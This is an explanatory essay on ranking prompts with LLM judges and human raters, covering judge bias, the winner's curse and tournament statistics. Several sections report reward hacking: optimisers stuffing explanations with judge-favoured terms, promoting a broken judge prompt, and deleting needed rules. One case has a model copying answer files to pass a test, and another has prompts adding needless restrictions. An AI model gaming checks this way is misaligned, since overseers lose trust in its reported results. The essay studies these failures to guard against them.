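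A prompt controls length more directly than any other feature of style. In the medical study, an answer twice as long as usual ranked 1.31 places higher, after allowing for which model wrote it and which judged it. This bias is different from self-preference, and a judge from another model family may well share it. Favoring longer answers isn't always an error, though. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that their judges gave longer outputs higher scores, but the link disappeared once they took human scores into account, which suggests that people liked the longer outputs too. The shop would need to know whether its customers do, because if they want short replies and the judge favors long ones, variant A loses unfairly.

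None of these experiments ranked several prompts on a single target model, so they don't show how often style changes the order of prompts. A team can check its own ranking by having an unrelated model rewrite all the outputs in one style, without changing the content, and then running the judge again. If the order changes, the original ranking depended partly on style. Whether this is a problem depends on the task, since a warm tone is part of a good customer email but has little to do with extracting dates from a contract.

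If the prompts run on different models, the family bonus no longer cancels out. This happens whenever a team tests whether a better prompt on a cheap model can match its current prompt on an expensive one. In the last column of the table, only B runs on a relative of the judge, and it overtakes A even though its style gets no bonus. Sol's partiality is worth almost three places out of eight, and with a judge that partial, the comparison would mostly measure the judge's preference for its relatives.

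### When one model chooses the prompt and grades it

Wu and colleagues encountered this form of circularity with the Prompt Duel Optimizer. It did not distort the final scores in their multiple-choice tests, because those came from an answer key. If Llama 3.3 had picked a prompt for the wrong reasons, the mistake would have shown up in the prompt's accuracy. On the MS MARCO search queries, however, the same Llama model wrote the prompts, judged the duels and graded the winners, though it had the dataset's reference answers when grading.

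To test whether Llama's scores merely reflected its own bias, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from PDO and ten from its competitor SPO and had four other models grade the same outputs on the same five-point scale.

| Grader | PDO | SPO | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
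| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

If the whole margin had come from a preference specific to Llama, it should have disappeared under the other graders. Their margins averaged 0.15, which is most of the original. But the newest grader's margin was only half the original, and the test covered one of the four types of query. The test also can't rule out a preference that all five models share.

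A small test with people provides some evidence on that last possibility. Ten graduate students compared PDO's and SPO's answers to 20 questions without knowing which was which. On average, 87% of them preferred the answer that Llama had scored higher. This is good agreement, but Wu and colleagues had chosen the 20 questions because Llama gave the two answers different scores. The test therefore didn't cover pairs that Llama scored as equal, where it may have missed real differences. The students also didn't see the reference answers, so they could have mistaken a fluent wrong answer for a correct one.

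Both tests used prompts from a fairly short search, and a longer search would give PDO more chances to find stylistic patterns that the judge favors.

### Asking a judge from another family

The usual remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a different model family. This is a sensible default, but it has two weaknesses apart from any errors the families may share.

Models can be related without sharing a name, because developers often train a model on text that another model generated. *Preference Leakage* (Li, 2026) found that judges favour models trained on text from a model related to the judge. A team can't easily check for this, because developers seldom publish a full list of their training data.

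The other weakness is that an outside judge can be biased too. Han and Kim calculated how much more each of their five judges favoured a given company's chatbots than the Chatbot Arena voters did. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's chatbots by 10 percentage points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured them by 24. A team that chose Luna over Opus to get a neutral judgment of Claude's outputs would therefore have increased the bias. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Google's chatbots by 16 points, as the theory of family preference predicts, but Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Anthropic's chatbots 10 points less than the voters did.

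These preferences changed the final ranking. The voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh out of nine chatbots, while the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges both placed it fourth, which may be justified.

### What a second judge adds

Han and Kim mainly asked whether a conclusion becomes more trustworthy when a judge from another company also reaches it. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results. They used 4,000 contests among nine chatbots, each with one human vote. Every judge saw each contest in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

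Every judge had low agreement with individual votes (median kappa 0.22), but their rankings varied from good to nearly useless. Haiku and Flash-Lite (tau 0.89) each reversed only two of the 36 pairs of chatbots, Opus and Sonnet (0.67) each reversed six, and Luna (0.17) reversed 15.

Han and Kim counted how often a judge, or two judges in agreement, reached a clear conclusion on the 23 pairs of chatbots where the vote had a clear winner, and how often that conclusion matched the voters' choice.

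| Source of the conclusion | Clear conclusions out of 23 | Matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Majority of all five judges | 21 | 20 |

On average, requiring a second judge raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. All of that gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite brought no improvement, because each reached one wrong conclusion and it was the same one. But any pairing that included Luna left 15 of the 23 questions without an answer.

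A second judge therefore helps detect a bad one. If two judges often disagree, at least one of them is unsuitable, though the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is much weaker evidence. A team with no human votes would see Haiku and Luna agree on a pair, or Haiku and Flash-Lite agree, and couldn't tell which of the two situations it was in.

Shared errors would explain why agreement among judges is such weak evidence. Suppose three judges each disagree with the voter on a third of contests. If their disagreements were independent, all three would disagree with the voter on about one contest in 27, or 3.7%. Han and Kim calculated an expected rate of 3.5% from the actual disagreement rates of Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. The observed rate was 15.8%, more than four times as high.

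With only one vote per contest, this can't prove that the models share a bias. If a voter picks a reply that most people would think worse, every competent judge will disagree with that voter. Han and Kim suspect that such votes account for a good part of the 15.8%. When the results were combined for each pair of chatbots, so that the quirks of individual voters averaged out, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion. Collecting several votes on each contest would settle the matter by showing which verdicts go against most people.

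The study has other limits. Its favorable replication result depends entirely on Luna, which might have done better with its reasoning turned on. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons. They ranked chatbots from several companies, not prompts. Prompt variants run on one target model would avoid most of the family preference, but they probably differ less in quality, so a shared preference for a certain style or length could more easily reverse their order.

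### Panels of judges

A second judge can help expose a bad one, but the evidence for larger panels is discouraging. The majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges produced a tau of 0.78, below the 0.89 that Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached alone. Han and Kim cite similar results by Guneet Kohli, who found that panel members' errors were strongly correlated and that the best single judge matched or beat the panel.

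The arithmetic shows why. If n judges are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, this comes to two. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 2.3.

Agreement among model judges doesn't guarantee that human raters will agree with them either. Han and Kim recount that in September 2026 the Arena team had twelve models judge 1,460 English contests from that year. Most of the models favoured their own replies and those of sibling models, and the models agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same reply, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement must again come from the voters' own inconsistency, and nobody knows how often a second voter would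 have agreed with the first. Still, a team that saw twelve models agree would probably expect the voter to agree with them much more often than this.

A panel's verdicts also depend on which judges are in it. Awuni and colleagues started with a panel of one judge from each of their four model families. When they changed it so that one judge shared a family with one of the two competitors, 18.5% of the outcomes changed. A team that uses a panel to compare prompts on different models should balance the families and report each judge's ranking separately, so that readers can see when a result depends on one judge.

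A panel of models can't show that its members are right. To show that, researchers have to compare at least one judge with human verdicts on the same task. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) had 38 people compare replies from a Llama 3 model with replies by human writers in one training scenario. They then tested candidate LLM judges against those verdicts and used the best-performing set-up, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, on three further scenarios. The reason to trust Gemini was its agreement with the 38 people, even though it also comes from a different model family than Llama.

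## What happens when prompts are tuned to raise a judge's score

Software that searches for a better prompt may write and score hundreds of them, keep the one with the highest score, and reword it to produce the next batch. A prompt can score highest because it is better or because the judge overrates it, and the search keeps it either way. Small scoring errors that would hardly affect a ranking of three prompts can therefore decide which prompt the search selects.

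### How search selects for the judge's errors

Suppose a model rewords the shop's prompt A many times, and all the versions are equally good. Each deserves 70 out of 100, but the judge's score for each version is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Versions scored | Expected score of the top version | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 74 | 70 |
| 20 | 79 | 70 |
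| 100 | 83 | 70 |

After 100 versions, the shop sees a gain of about 13 points, all of it judge error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The error in this example is noise, so a fresh set of scores for the winner would fall back to about 70. Bias can instead build up from round to round. Suppose the judge gives six extra points to any reply that opens with an apology. A prompt version with an instruction to apologize starts with an advantage, and if it wins, the next batch keeps that instruction. That batch may gain another bonus by adding something else the judge overrates, such as a restatement of the customer's complaint. Testing the winner on new emails doesn't remove these bonuses, because the judge overrates the same features there.

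Reward hacking occurs when a prompt's score rises because of a flaw in the measurement while the task is done no better. It requires no intent, because an optimiser can produce it just by keeping the prompts that score well.

### How much chance alone can add

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect on tasks with an answer key, where no LLM judge could add errors. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, producing four versions at a time. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test items. Hu and Tang then scored the results on 600 items that were not used for selection.

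With 16 test items, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600 unseen items. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In earlier exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the instruction they replaced.

Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an established prompt optimiser, on sorting questions by type and bank customers' messages by topic. GEPA used 16 items to choose among its candidate prompts.

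| Task and starting point | Gain on the 16 items | Gain on unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, simple prompt | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Bank messages, simple prompt | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Questions, already tuned prompt | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Bank messages, already tuned prompt | 25.0 | 4.1 |

About half of the first gain was real, so tuning a crude prompt can be well worth the effort. Almost none of the gain from prompts that GEPA had already tuned was real. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this doesn't discredit them, but it does show that a team can learn little from the score the optimiser displays as it runs.

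### Wahi's cases

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what went wrong over several months of tuning prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. An optimiser rewrote the prompts, mostly using LLM judges to assess whether they had improved.

In one case, a model had to find faulty contract clauses and explain what was wrong with them. A judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers and gave great weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those terms. This vocabulary raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding defects did not change. The original 23.1% may have been too low, since Wahi also saw a judge reject a correct explanation for lacking a standard phrase.

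A loop that was tuning the judge's own prompt aimed to bring the judge's code-quality scores closer to reference scores on a five-point scale. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the judge began to return prose without scores. The evaluation software silently filled in a 3 for everything. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the broken prompt.

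A constant score can have a lower average error than a judge. If people give three projects 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4 and 5, the judge is off by 1.33 points on average. A flat 3 is off by only 0.67, although it doesn't distinguish between the projects.

Another failure began with a wrong label. Software that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a contract as compliant whenever its record lacked a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer had written that the contract broke the rules. One mislabelled contract did not contain mandatory tax clauses. The model correctly reported that these were missing, but the judge followed the label and marked the answer wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt to fix the apparent mistake. A better judge would not have helped, because this one was already following the label it was given.

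Wahi also tuned a judge's prompt on 15 software projects until its scores matched the human scores exactly on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 projects, the same prompt matched only 51.9%. If the 54 include the original 15, it matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But the labels for those 39 came from a model that Wahi had calibrated to human scores, so the drop may be due partly to that model's errors and partly to overfitting the prompt to the 15 tuning projects.

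The evidence has serious limits. Wahi is the only author, the systems are private, and all the models came from one family. Most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. The report also contradicts itself. It gives the size of the tuning set first as 15 and later as ten. It says a human audit caught the broken prompt, then lists the same incident among those the automatic checks caught.

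These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. In a run on Wahi's largest suite, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 test cases it used and by 10.5 points on 19 others. This suggests that the prompt was not simply overfitted to the 81 cases. It is weaker evidence about whether the prompt exploited the judge, because an LLM judge graded both groups.

A second paper, Wahi (2026), *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares how reward hacking can arise from training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompts. It reuses these cases and reports no new experiments with language models, so it is not independent evidence.

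### Prompts that add their own restrictions

Singhal and colleagues looked for gaming across a larger set of prompts when they compared PrefPO with TextGrad, an older optimiser in which a model criticises the outputs and rewrites the prompt accordingly. The test used 148 writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. Both optimisers rewrote each task's original prompt to make the target model meet the requirements more reliably.

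Some of the new prompts made the task requirements stricter. For a task that required at least 50 sentences, TextGrad's prompt required exactly 65. Other prompts banned words that the task allowed. GPT-4.1 judged whether each prompt contained such unnecessary restrictions, by a majority of three votes.

| Prompts | Flagged as gaming | Length relative to original | Tasks passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
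| Original | 12.8% | 1 | – |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 | 75.7% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.7 | 82.4% |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 14.7 | 84.5% |

PrefPO's prompts drew fewer than half as many flags as TextGrad's, and their pass rate was almost as high. Singhal and colleagues suggest that comparing outputs in pairs leads to more cautious edits. Length may also explain some of the difference, because a longer prompt has more room for unnecessary rules.

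No person checked the flags. Sixteen people rated some of the prompts, but only for readability, maintainability and how well they specified the task. GPT-4.1's three votes were usually unanimous, which shows only that it was consistent. It also wrote the first alternative prompt in each PrefPO run, so it may have somewhat favored its own writing.

The definition of gaming was also broad. One worked example shown to the judge involves a template for an advert of under 200 words. The prompt caps the template at 150 words to leave room for details the user will add later, and this sensible precaution counts as gaming. The 12.8% rate for the original prompts also suggests the judge flagged some harmless instructions. The gap between the two optimisers is more believable than either optimiser's rate alone.

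Many of these restrictions are also milder than the preamble in Wahi's case. A 65-sentence answer satisfies a request for at least 50, but it gives the user a longer answer than necessary, which the pass rate doesn't measure.

### Gains that survive a change of judge

Tuning against a judge can also produce real improvements. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions, using feedback from either a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, or a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. Both judges then scored the tuned prompts' answers to 2,541 other questions. The averages below are out of 100 and cover four target models.

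| Judge used for tuning | Average gain with the same judge | Average gain with the other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (lenient) | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (strict) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

The gains stayed positive for all four models in both directions, so they did not come only from the quirks of one judge. The strict judge's feedback led to some overfitting, as the prompts included rules about particular articles of law from the tuning questions. The lenient judge's feedback led to more general advice on how to structure an answer. With only two judges, it is hard to know whether leniency caused the difference.

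Elganayni and colleagues also read answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible than before. This is encouraging, but these were the most favourable cases, and all ten answers had become longer. If both judges prefer longer answers, that could explain part of the gain under each.

### Better judges and second judges

One way to respond to reward hacking is to improve the judge. Wahi refined the code-quality judge's rubric over four rounds and made no progress. Wahi then had the judge give its explanation before the score, which raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9% (from 23 to 28 of 54 projects).

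Even a judge that applies its rubric perfectly can reward the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this problem in training a model's weights rather than in tuning prompts. The trained model beat the original under the rubric, but lost when similarly strong judges compared the answers without it. The rubric left out qualities such as conciseness and factual precision. For the shop, a rubric that rewards politeness and completeness but doesn't mention length would encourage longer and longer emails.

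A second judge that takes no part in the search can show when tuning starts to exploit the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which is also about training weights, regularly grades the outputs with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If the second judge is only stricter, its scores will be lower but should still rise with the first judge's. Suppose the tuning judge gives three successive winners 70, 78 and 85, while the second judge gives them 62, 69 and 66. The last step looks like exploitation, which is a reason for the shop to go back to the middle prompt. If a prompt exploits a weakness that both judges share, both scores will rise and the comparison won't detect the problem.

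### Unseen test cases

The standard protection against the winner's curse is to score the starting prompt and the winner on inputs that had no influence on the search. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is necessary even though the model learns nothing from the test data. Picking the prompt with the highest score on a set of examples is enough to inflate that score.

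In Hu and Tang's 16-item loops, scoring both prompts on 64 unseen items removed the average bias in the reported gain and used a tenth of the search budget. The typical error in a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. Detecting an improvement of a few points takes a few hundred items. Wahi's smaller suites had four to eight unseen cases each, so one case could move the result by 12 to 25 points.

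The shop also has to keep the unseen cases out of the tuning. If it checks them after every round and keeps the prompt that does best on them, it is tuning the prompt to those cases too.

Testing prompts on new inputs doesn't correct a judge's bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example about choosing treatments. A predictive model is accurate overall but wrong about the extreme treatment that the search selects. It predicts an excellent result where the real benefit is zero, even with separate data for choosing and testing. Similarly, Wahi's preamble would probably have scored just as well with its judge on new contracts.

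### Checks that use no model

Some failures are easy to catch with ordinary software. A program can reject a prompt whose outputs it can't read, and it should count a missing score as a failure rather than as a 3. It can also limit the prompt's length and search the prompt for sentences copied from the test cases.

Wahi recommends adding a test case that no honest answer can pass. The idea came by accident, from a case in a suite of 47 that required the model to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. Some runs passed this case because the model had found files with the expected answers and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47. Without access to files, it scored 68.1%.

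In about 50 rounds of tuning, Wahi's automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the checks on the text and an LLM review, but then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Comparing pass rates doesn't require a model, but LLM judges had produced some of the verdicts used to calculate them.

Automated checks catch only the problems that someone thought to specify. Singhal and colleagues used programs to check the requirements and choose the final prompts, but the prompts still contained unnecessary restrictions. If anything, the checks encouraged these restrictions, because a prompt that demands 65 sentences is more likely to produce a response that passes a test for at least 50.

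### Reading the winning prompt

A person who read the prompts in Wahi's cases could have spotted the placeholder, the missing tax rules and the preamble. Wahi suggests asking whether each new rule would still be right if somebody replaced all the test cases. A refund deadline from the shop's policy passes this test, but one that the optimiser inferred from three failed emails doesn't, even if the number is the same.

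Long prompts are harder to review. One TextGrad prompt asking for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop was 4,002 characters long, and much of it was about permitted characters and line endings. PrefPO's version was 350 characters long and passed just as often. Limiting prompt length therefore makes the review quicker and more reliable.

Reading a prompt shows what it asks for, but not how the model will respond. Wahi's second paper stresses that a small, readable change can have large effects. The reader also has to look at outputs, preferably including some whose scores rose sharply.

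### A final comparison by people

The most direct way to test whether tuning has helped is to show people replies to unseen emails from the starting prompt and the winning prompt, in random order and without labels. These raters should have taken no part in the tuning. Someone who has watched the scores throughout will recognise the winning prompt's style and may have come to prefer the kind of reply the judge scores highly. If the raters' verdicts had guided the tuning, it could have exploited their tastes just as it can exploit a judge's scoring.

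A comparison like this can detect large differences but not small ones. If people prefer the winner on 60 of 100 emails, the 95% range runs from about 50% to 70%, so the result is barely distinguishable from an even split. Someone who knows the refund policy should still check the replies that mention refunds. The raters' verdicts can later help correct the judge's scores.

The comparison needs to include the starting prompt, because two tuned prompts may both owe their high scores to the same weakness in the judge. If people see no difference between the winner and the original, the shop has little reason to replace a short prompt its staff understand with a long one they don't.

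## Running the ranking with human raters

Human raters can compare outputs in pairs, as an LLM judge does. How trustworthy the result is depends mostly on what the team decides before rating starts.

### Choosing the raters

The shop could ask its customers, its customer service staff or the people who wrote the prompts. Customers know which reply they would prefer, but not whether it follows the refund policy. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) looked at the criteria domain experts, lay users and a language model proposed for judging outputs. Lay users emphasised clarity, readability, format and tone, and paid less attention to technical correctness. Their views cost little to collect if the team already runs usability tests.

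Staff can spot a false promise, but they may like thorough replies that customers find tiresome. The prompt writers are the easiest people to recruit and know exactly what the product is for. But they may have a favourite prompt, and they can often guess which prompt produced an unlabelled reply.

The shop can have staff mark every reply that gets the policy wrong, then have customers choose between the others. Each rejected reply has to count as a loss for its prompt. If the shop dropped those replies instead, a prompt that sometimes promises refunds the shop doesn't owe would be ranked only on its other replies.

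### Preparing the inputs and outputs

The shop should draw its emails at random from recent traffic and leave out any it used to write or tune the prompts. Emails that staff make up tend to cover the cases the prompt writers already thought of. If a random sample would contain too few emails about locked accounts, the shop can sample each type of email separately and weight the results by how common each type is.

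On many emails, the competing replies will be almost the same. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) uses "prompts" to mean users' inputs. It proposes giving raters the inputs on which the models' outputs differ most, as estimated from the probabilities the models assign to the text. This reduces ties but exaggerates the difference between the competitors. Suppose A and B write equivalent replies to 80 of 100 emails, and A wins 15 of the other 20. If raters see only those 20, A's win rate is 75%, but on all 100 it is 55%, with ties counted as half a win.

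The shop then generates every reply once, with the same model version and settings, and saves it. If the model wrote a new reply for each rater, two raters who disagreed might have read different texts.

Raters should see the replies without the prompts' names, in the same font and layout, and with left and right assigned at random. The order of the pairs needs shuffling too. If raters finish all the pairs comparing prompts A and B before they start on B and C, any change in their standards over the day will affect one comparison more than the other.

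### Writing and piloting the instructions

The instructions should explain who will read the replies, what makes one reply better than another and when to declare a tie. A few raters then try the instructions on about 20 pairs of replies, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the parts that caused them.

A pilot also lets people find out what their criteria are. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns criteria into automatic checks. Most of them worked on a prompt that extracts names from 100 tweets. The participants graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool picked the checks that best matched their grades. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept changing those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

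Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the extracted items were proper nouns. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another, who had chosen criteria before grading anything, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

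The study is small, and its participants graded single outputs. Pairwise comparison may be less prone to drift, since the rater applies the same standard to both replies in a pair. But the weight a rater gives to warmth or brevity can still shift between pairs. The best protection is to let the criteria change during the pilot and then freeze them. Repeating a few early pairs at the end shows whether the raters' criteria kept changing.

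The judgements from the pilot shouldn't count towards the final ranking. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* raises the possibility that some apparent drift is a reaction to the particular outputs people read. After its participants reviewed outputs, some themes became rarer in their criteria, perhaps because concrete examples narrowed their attention. If the shop's pilot emails all concern late parcels, its rubric may end up being mostly about tracking numbers.

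### Allowing ties and skips

People seem to use ties more than LLM judges do. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had non-expert raters and four LLM judges compare a model's outputs before and after training. By majority vote, the judges gave the trained model 63.3% wins, 23.3% ties and 13.3% losses. People gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses, which leaves about 41% for ties and split votes. Forcing raters to pick a winner would have made many of those results arbitrary.

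How a team counts ties can change its conclusion. If the team counts ties as half a win, the trained model scores 75% with LLM judges and 71% with people. If it excludes ties, the model scores 83% with LLM judges and 85% with people. The team should choose a rule in advance and publish wins, ties and losses separately.

Raters need separate buttons for skipping a comparison and for marking both replies as unusable. A tie between two good replies is harmless, but if raters reject both replies to every email about a double charge, the shop needs a new prompt.

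### Having several people judge the same pairs

If every rater sees different pairs, the team can't measure how much they agree. In *PanicToCalm* (2025), a paper on a counselling agent for panic attacks, three experts judged the same 50 pairs of responses in random order. Their agreement was 0.415 on a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The 95% interval ran from 0.208 to 0.622, so 50 shared pairs were too few to show whether agreement was poor or fairly good.

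Having several raters judge the same pairs uses up judgements that could have gone to new emails, and a new email usually helps the ranking more than a second opinion on an old one. A sensible compromise is to give every rater the same fixed subset of pairs and split the rest among them. Low agreement on that subset can come from careless rating, vague instructions or real differences in taste, so the team should read some of the disputed pairs before blaming the raters.

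### Choosing the next pair with Glicko

With three prompts, raters can judge every pair equally often. With more, it makes sense to concentrate on the pairs that matter, as Double Thompson Sampling does with an LLM judge. Tournaments with human raters have borrowed a method from chess to do this.

The Elo system gives each player a rating and updates it after every game. Its fundamental weakness, according to Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. Glickman's own system, Glicko, adds a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain a rating is. If r_i and r_j are the ratings of two prompts, then

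P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g × (r_i − r_j) / 400))

The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the opponent's deviation grows, so a lead over an opponent that has been tested little counts for less.

Suppose A and B both start with the usual rating of 1500 and deviation of 350, and A wins their first comparison. A rises to 1662, B falls to 1338, and both deviations shrink to 290. If many comparisons had already reduced both deviations to 80, the same win would have moved each rating by only 17 points. Glicko-2 also tracks volatility, which is how erratic a player's results are over time. This is useful for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for a prompt with saved outputs, which doesn't change.

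After that single win, the formula gives A an 80% chance of beating B again. Prodigy, a commercial annotation program, runs prompt tournaments with a similar method. In the demonstration on its *Prompt Engineering* page, the probability rises from 50% to 71% after one judgement. In an example from its *Large Language Models (LLMs)* guide, a prompt has an 83% chance of beating its rival after three judgements. A team that stops when the displayed probability looks convincing will often stop too early.

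### Combining the judgements

The final ranking can come from a different method than the one that picks the pairs. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested four ranking methods on human votes about language models. On 2,858 contests spread evenly over 11 models, the methods predicted unseen results about equally well, and three of them produced nearly the same order as a plain count of wins. The choice of method mattered more on 244,978 votes from Chatbot Arena, where some models had 30 times as many contests as others.

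Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and the Bradley–Terry model for small ones. They advise against Elo because its ratings depend on the order in which it processes the comparisons, and averaging over 1,000 random orders didn't make them stable. Their smaller data set was evenly balanced and far larger than most prompt rankings, so they did not directly test their advice for small, uneven sets. The advice is still reasonable, because the Bradley–Terry model uses all the votes at once and has no settings to tune. But if one prompt wins every comparison, the model gives it an infinite strength, and the team has to add a small penalty on large strengths.

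To estimate the uncertainty, the shop can resample its emails at random, with repeats allowed, and refit the ranking to the judgements on that sample. After doing this a thousand times, it can report how often A came first. It should also publish the number of comparisons and wins for each pair.

### A prompt tournament for a reading tutor

Holmes and colleagues used Prodigy to rank prompts for a program that helps students understand textbooks. When a student's summary of a page misses important content, the program presents a question about a passage, and Llama 3 writes a follow-up question based on the student's answer. The tournament compared six prompt templates for writing that follow-up. The Baseline template was already in use, and the team wrote the other five based on theories of learning and published prompt patterns.

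The eight judges were a faculty member, four doctoral students and three undergraduates. They trained on example pairs and a rubric that covered the question's format, how well it built on the student's answer and whether it suited adult learners. Each judge was supposed to make 30 decisions in two weeks, but the actual numbers ranged from 13 to 54, with a reported total of 213. After each round, the software scheduled another comparison between the two highest-rated templates.

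The Strategic Reading Coach came first and the Scaffolding Expert second. The table shows eight of the published pairings.

| First template | Second template | Estimated chance that the first wins | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Reading Coach | Scaffolding Expert | 81% | 55 |
| Strategic Reading Coach | Baseline | 100% | 14 |
| Strategic Reading Coach | Comprehension Monitor | 100% | 1 |
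| Scaffolding Expert | Comprehension Monitor | 100% | 0 |
| Baseline | Comprehension Monitor | 100% | 91 |
| Baseline | Socratic Guide | 85% | 23 |
| Baseline | Connection Builder | 77% | 2 |
| Comprehension Monitor | Connection Builder | 56% | 0 |

The winner's lead over the runner-up is fairly well supported. Holmes and colleagues don't report raw wins, but if the Coach won about 81% of the 55 trials, the 95% range is roughly 69% to 89%. The true range is wider because the same judges and student conversations appear in more than one trial.

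### How much the tournament shows

All eight judges belonged to the team that developed the program. They knew its purpose well, but they may have recognised the templates from their outputs. The rubric also favoured questions that make learners reflect on their reading strategies, and the winning template prompts the model for almost exactly that. Matching the rubric can't fully explain the win, because the rubric also favoured links to the learner's own experience, and the Connection Builder, which prompts the model for those, did badly. Still, outside teachers or the students might have ranked the templates differently.

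Holmes and colleagues report no measure of agreement between the judges. One judge made as many as a quarter of the decisions, so that person's taste could have strongly affected the order.

The software compared the Baseline with the Comprehension Monitor in 91 trials, though neither finished in the top two. Holmes and colleagues explain that the Baseline was ahead early on. That doesn't explain why the software kept pairing it with the Comprehension Monitor, which, according to the estimate of 100%, lost nearly every time. The result would have depended less on early luck if the software had run a minimum number of trials for every pair before it started choosing between them.

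Some of the most extreme win rates rest on almost no direct evidence. The Coach and the Scaffolding Expert are each estimated to beat the Comprehension Monitor 100% of the time, but raters compared the Coach with it only once and the Scaffolding Expert never. The estimates also don't fit on one Bradley–Terry scale. If the Baseline beats the Connection Builder 77% of the time, and the Comprehension Monitor beats the Connection Builder 56% of the time, the Baseline should beat the Comprehension Monitor about 72% of the time, not 100%. Explosion, which makes Prodigy, describes the algorithm as inspired by Glicko. Glicko's discount for uncertain ratings explains part of the gap but, with its standard settings, can't explain all of it.

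The published counts contain small errors too. The trials add up to 217, not 213, and one of the 15 possible pairs is missing. The reported average of 30.42 decisions per judge fits seven judges, not eight. These errors don't put the Coach's first place in doubt, but they make the lower ranks hard to check.

Holmes and colleagues credit the Coach's success to combining two patterns, giving the model a persona and defining the scope of the conversation. But they estimate that the Socratic Guide, which combines the same two patterns, would lose to the Coach 98% of the time. The tournament ranks whole templates, so finding out which part helps would require comparing versions that differ only in that part.

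The study also did not use an LLM judge. Running one on the same pairs would have been cheap and would have shown whether two weeks of human judging led to a different choice than the LLM's.

### Learning from choices among many prompts

A tournament becomes impractical with hundreds of candidates, because each one needs its own contests. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduced APOHF, a method that also learns from the prompts' wording. The user supplies a few examples of the task or a first attempt at a prompt, and a language model writes the candidates (200 in the main experiments). Another model turns each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small neural network then predicts the prompt's score, h(x), from its embedding, x.

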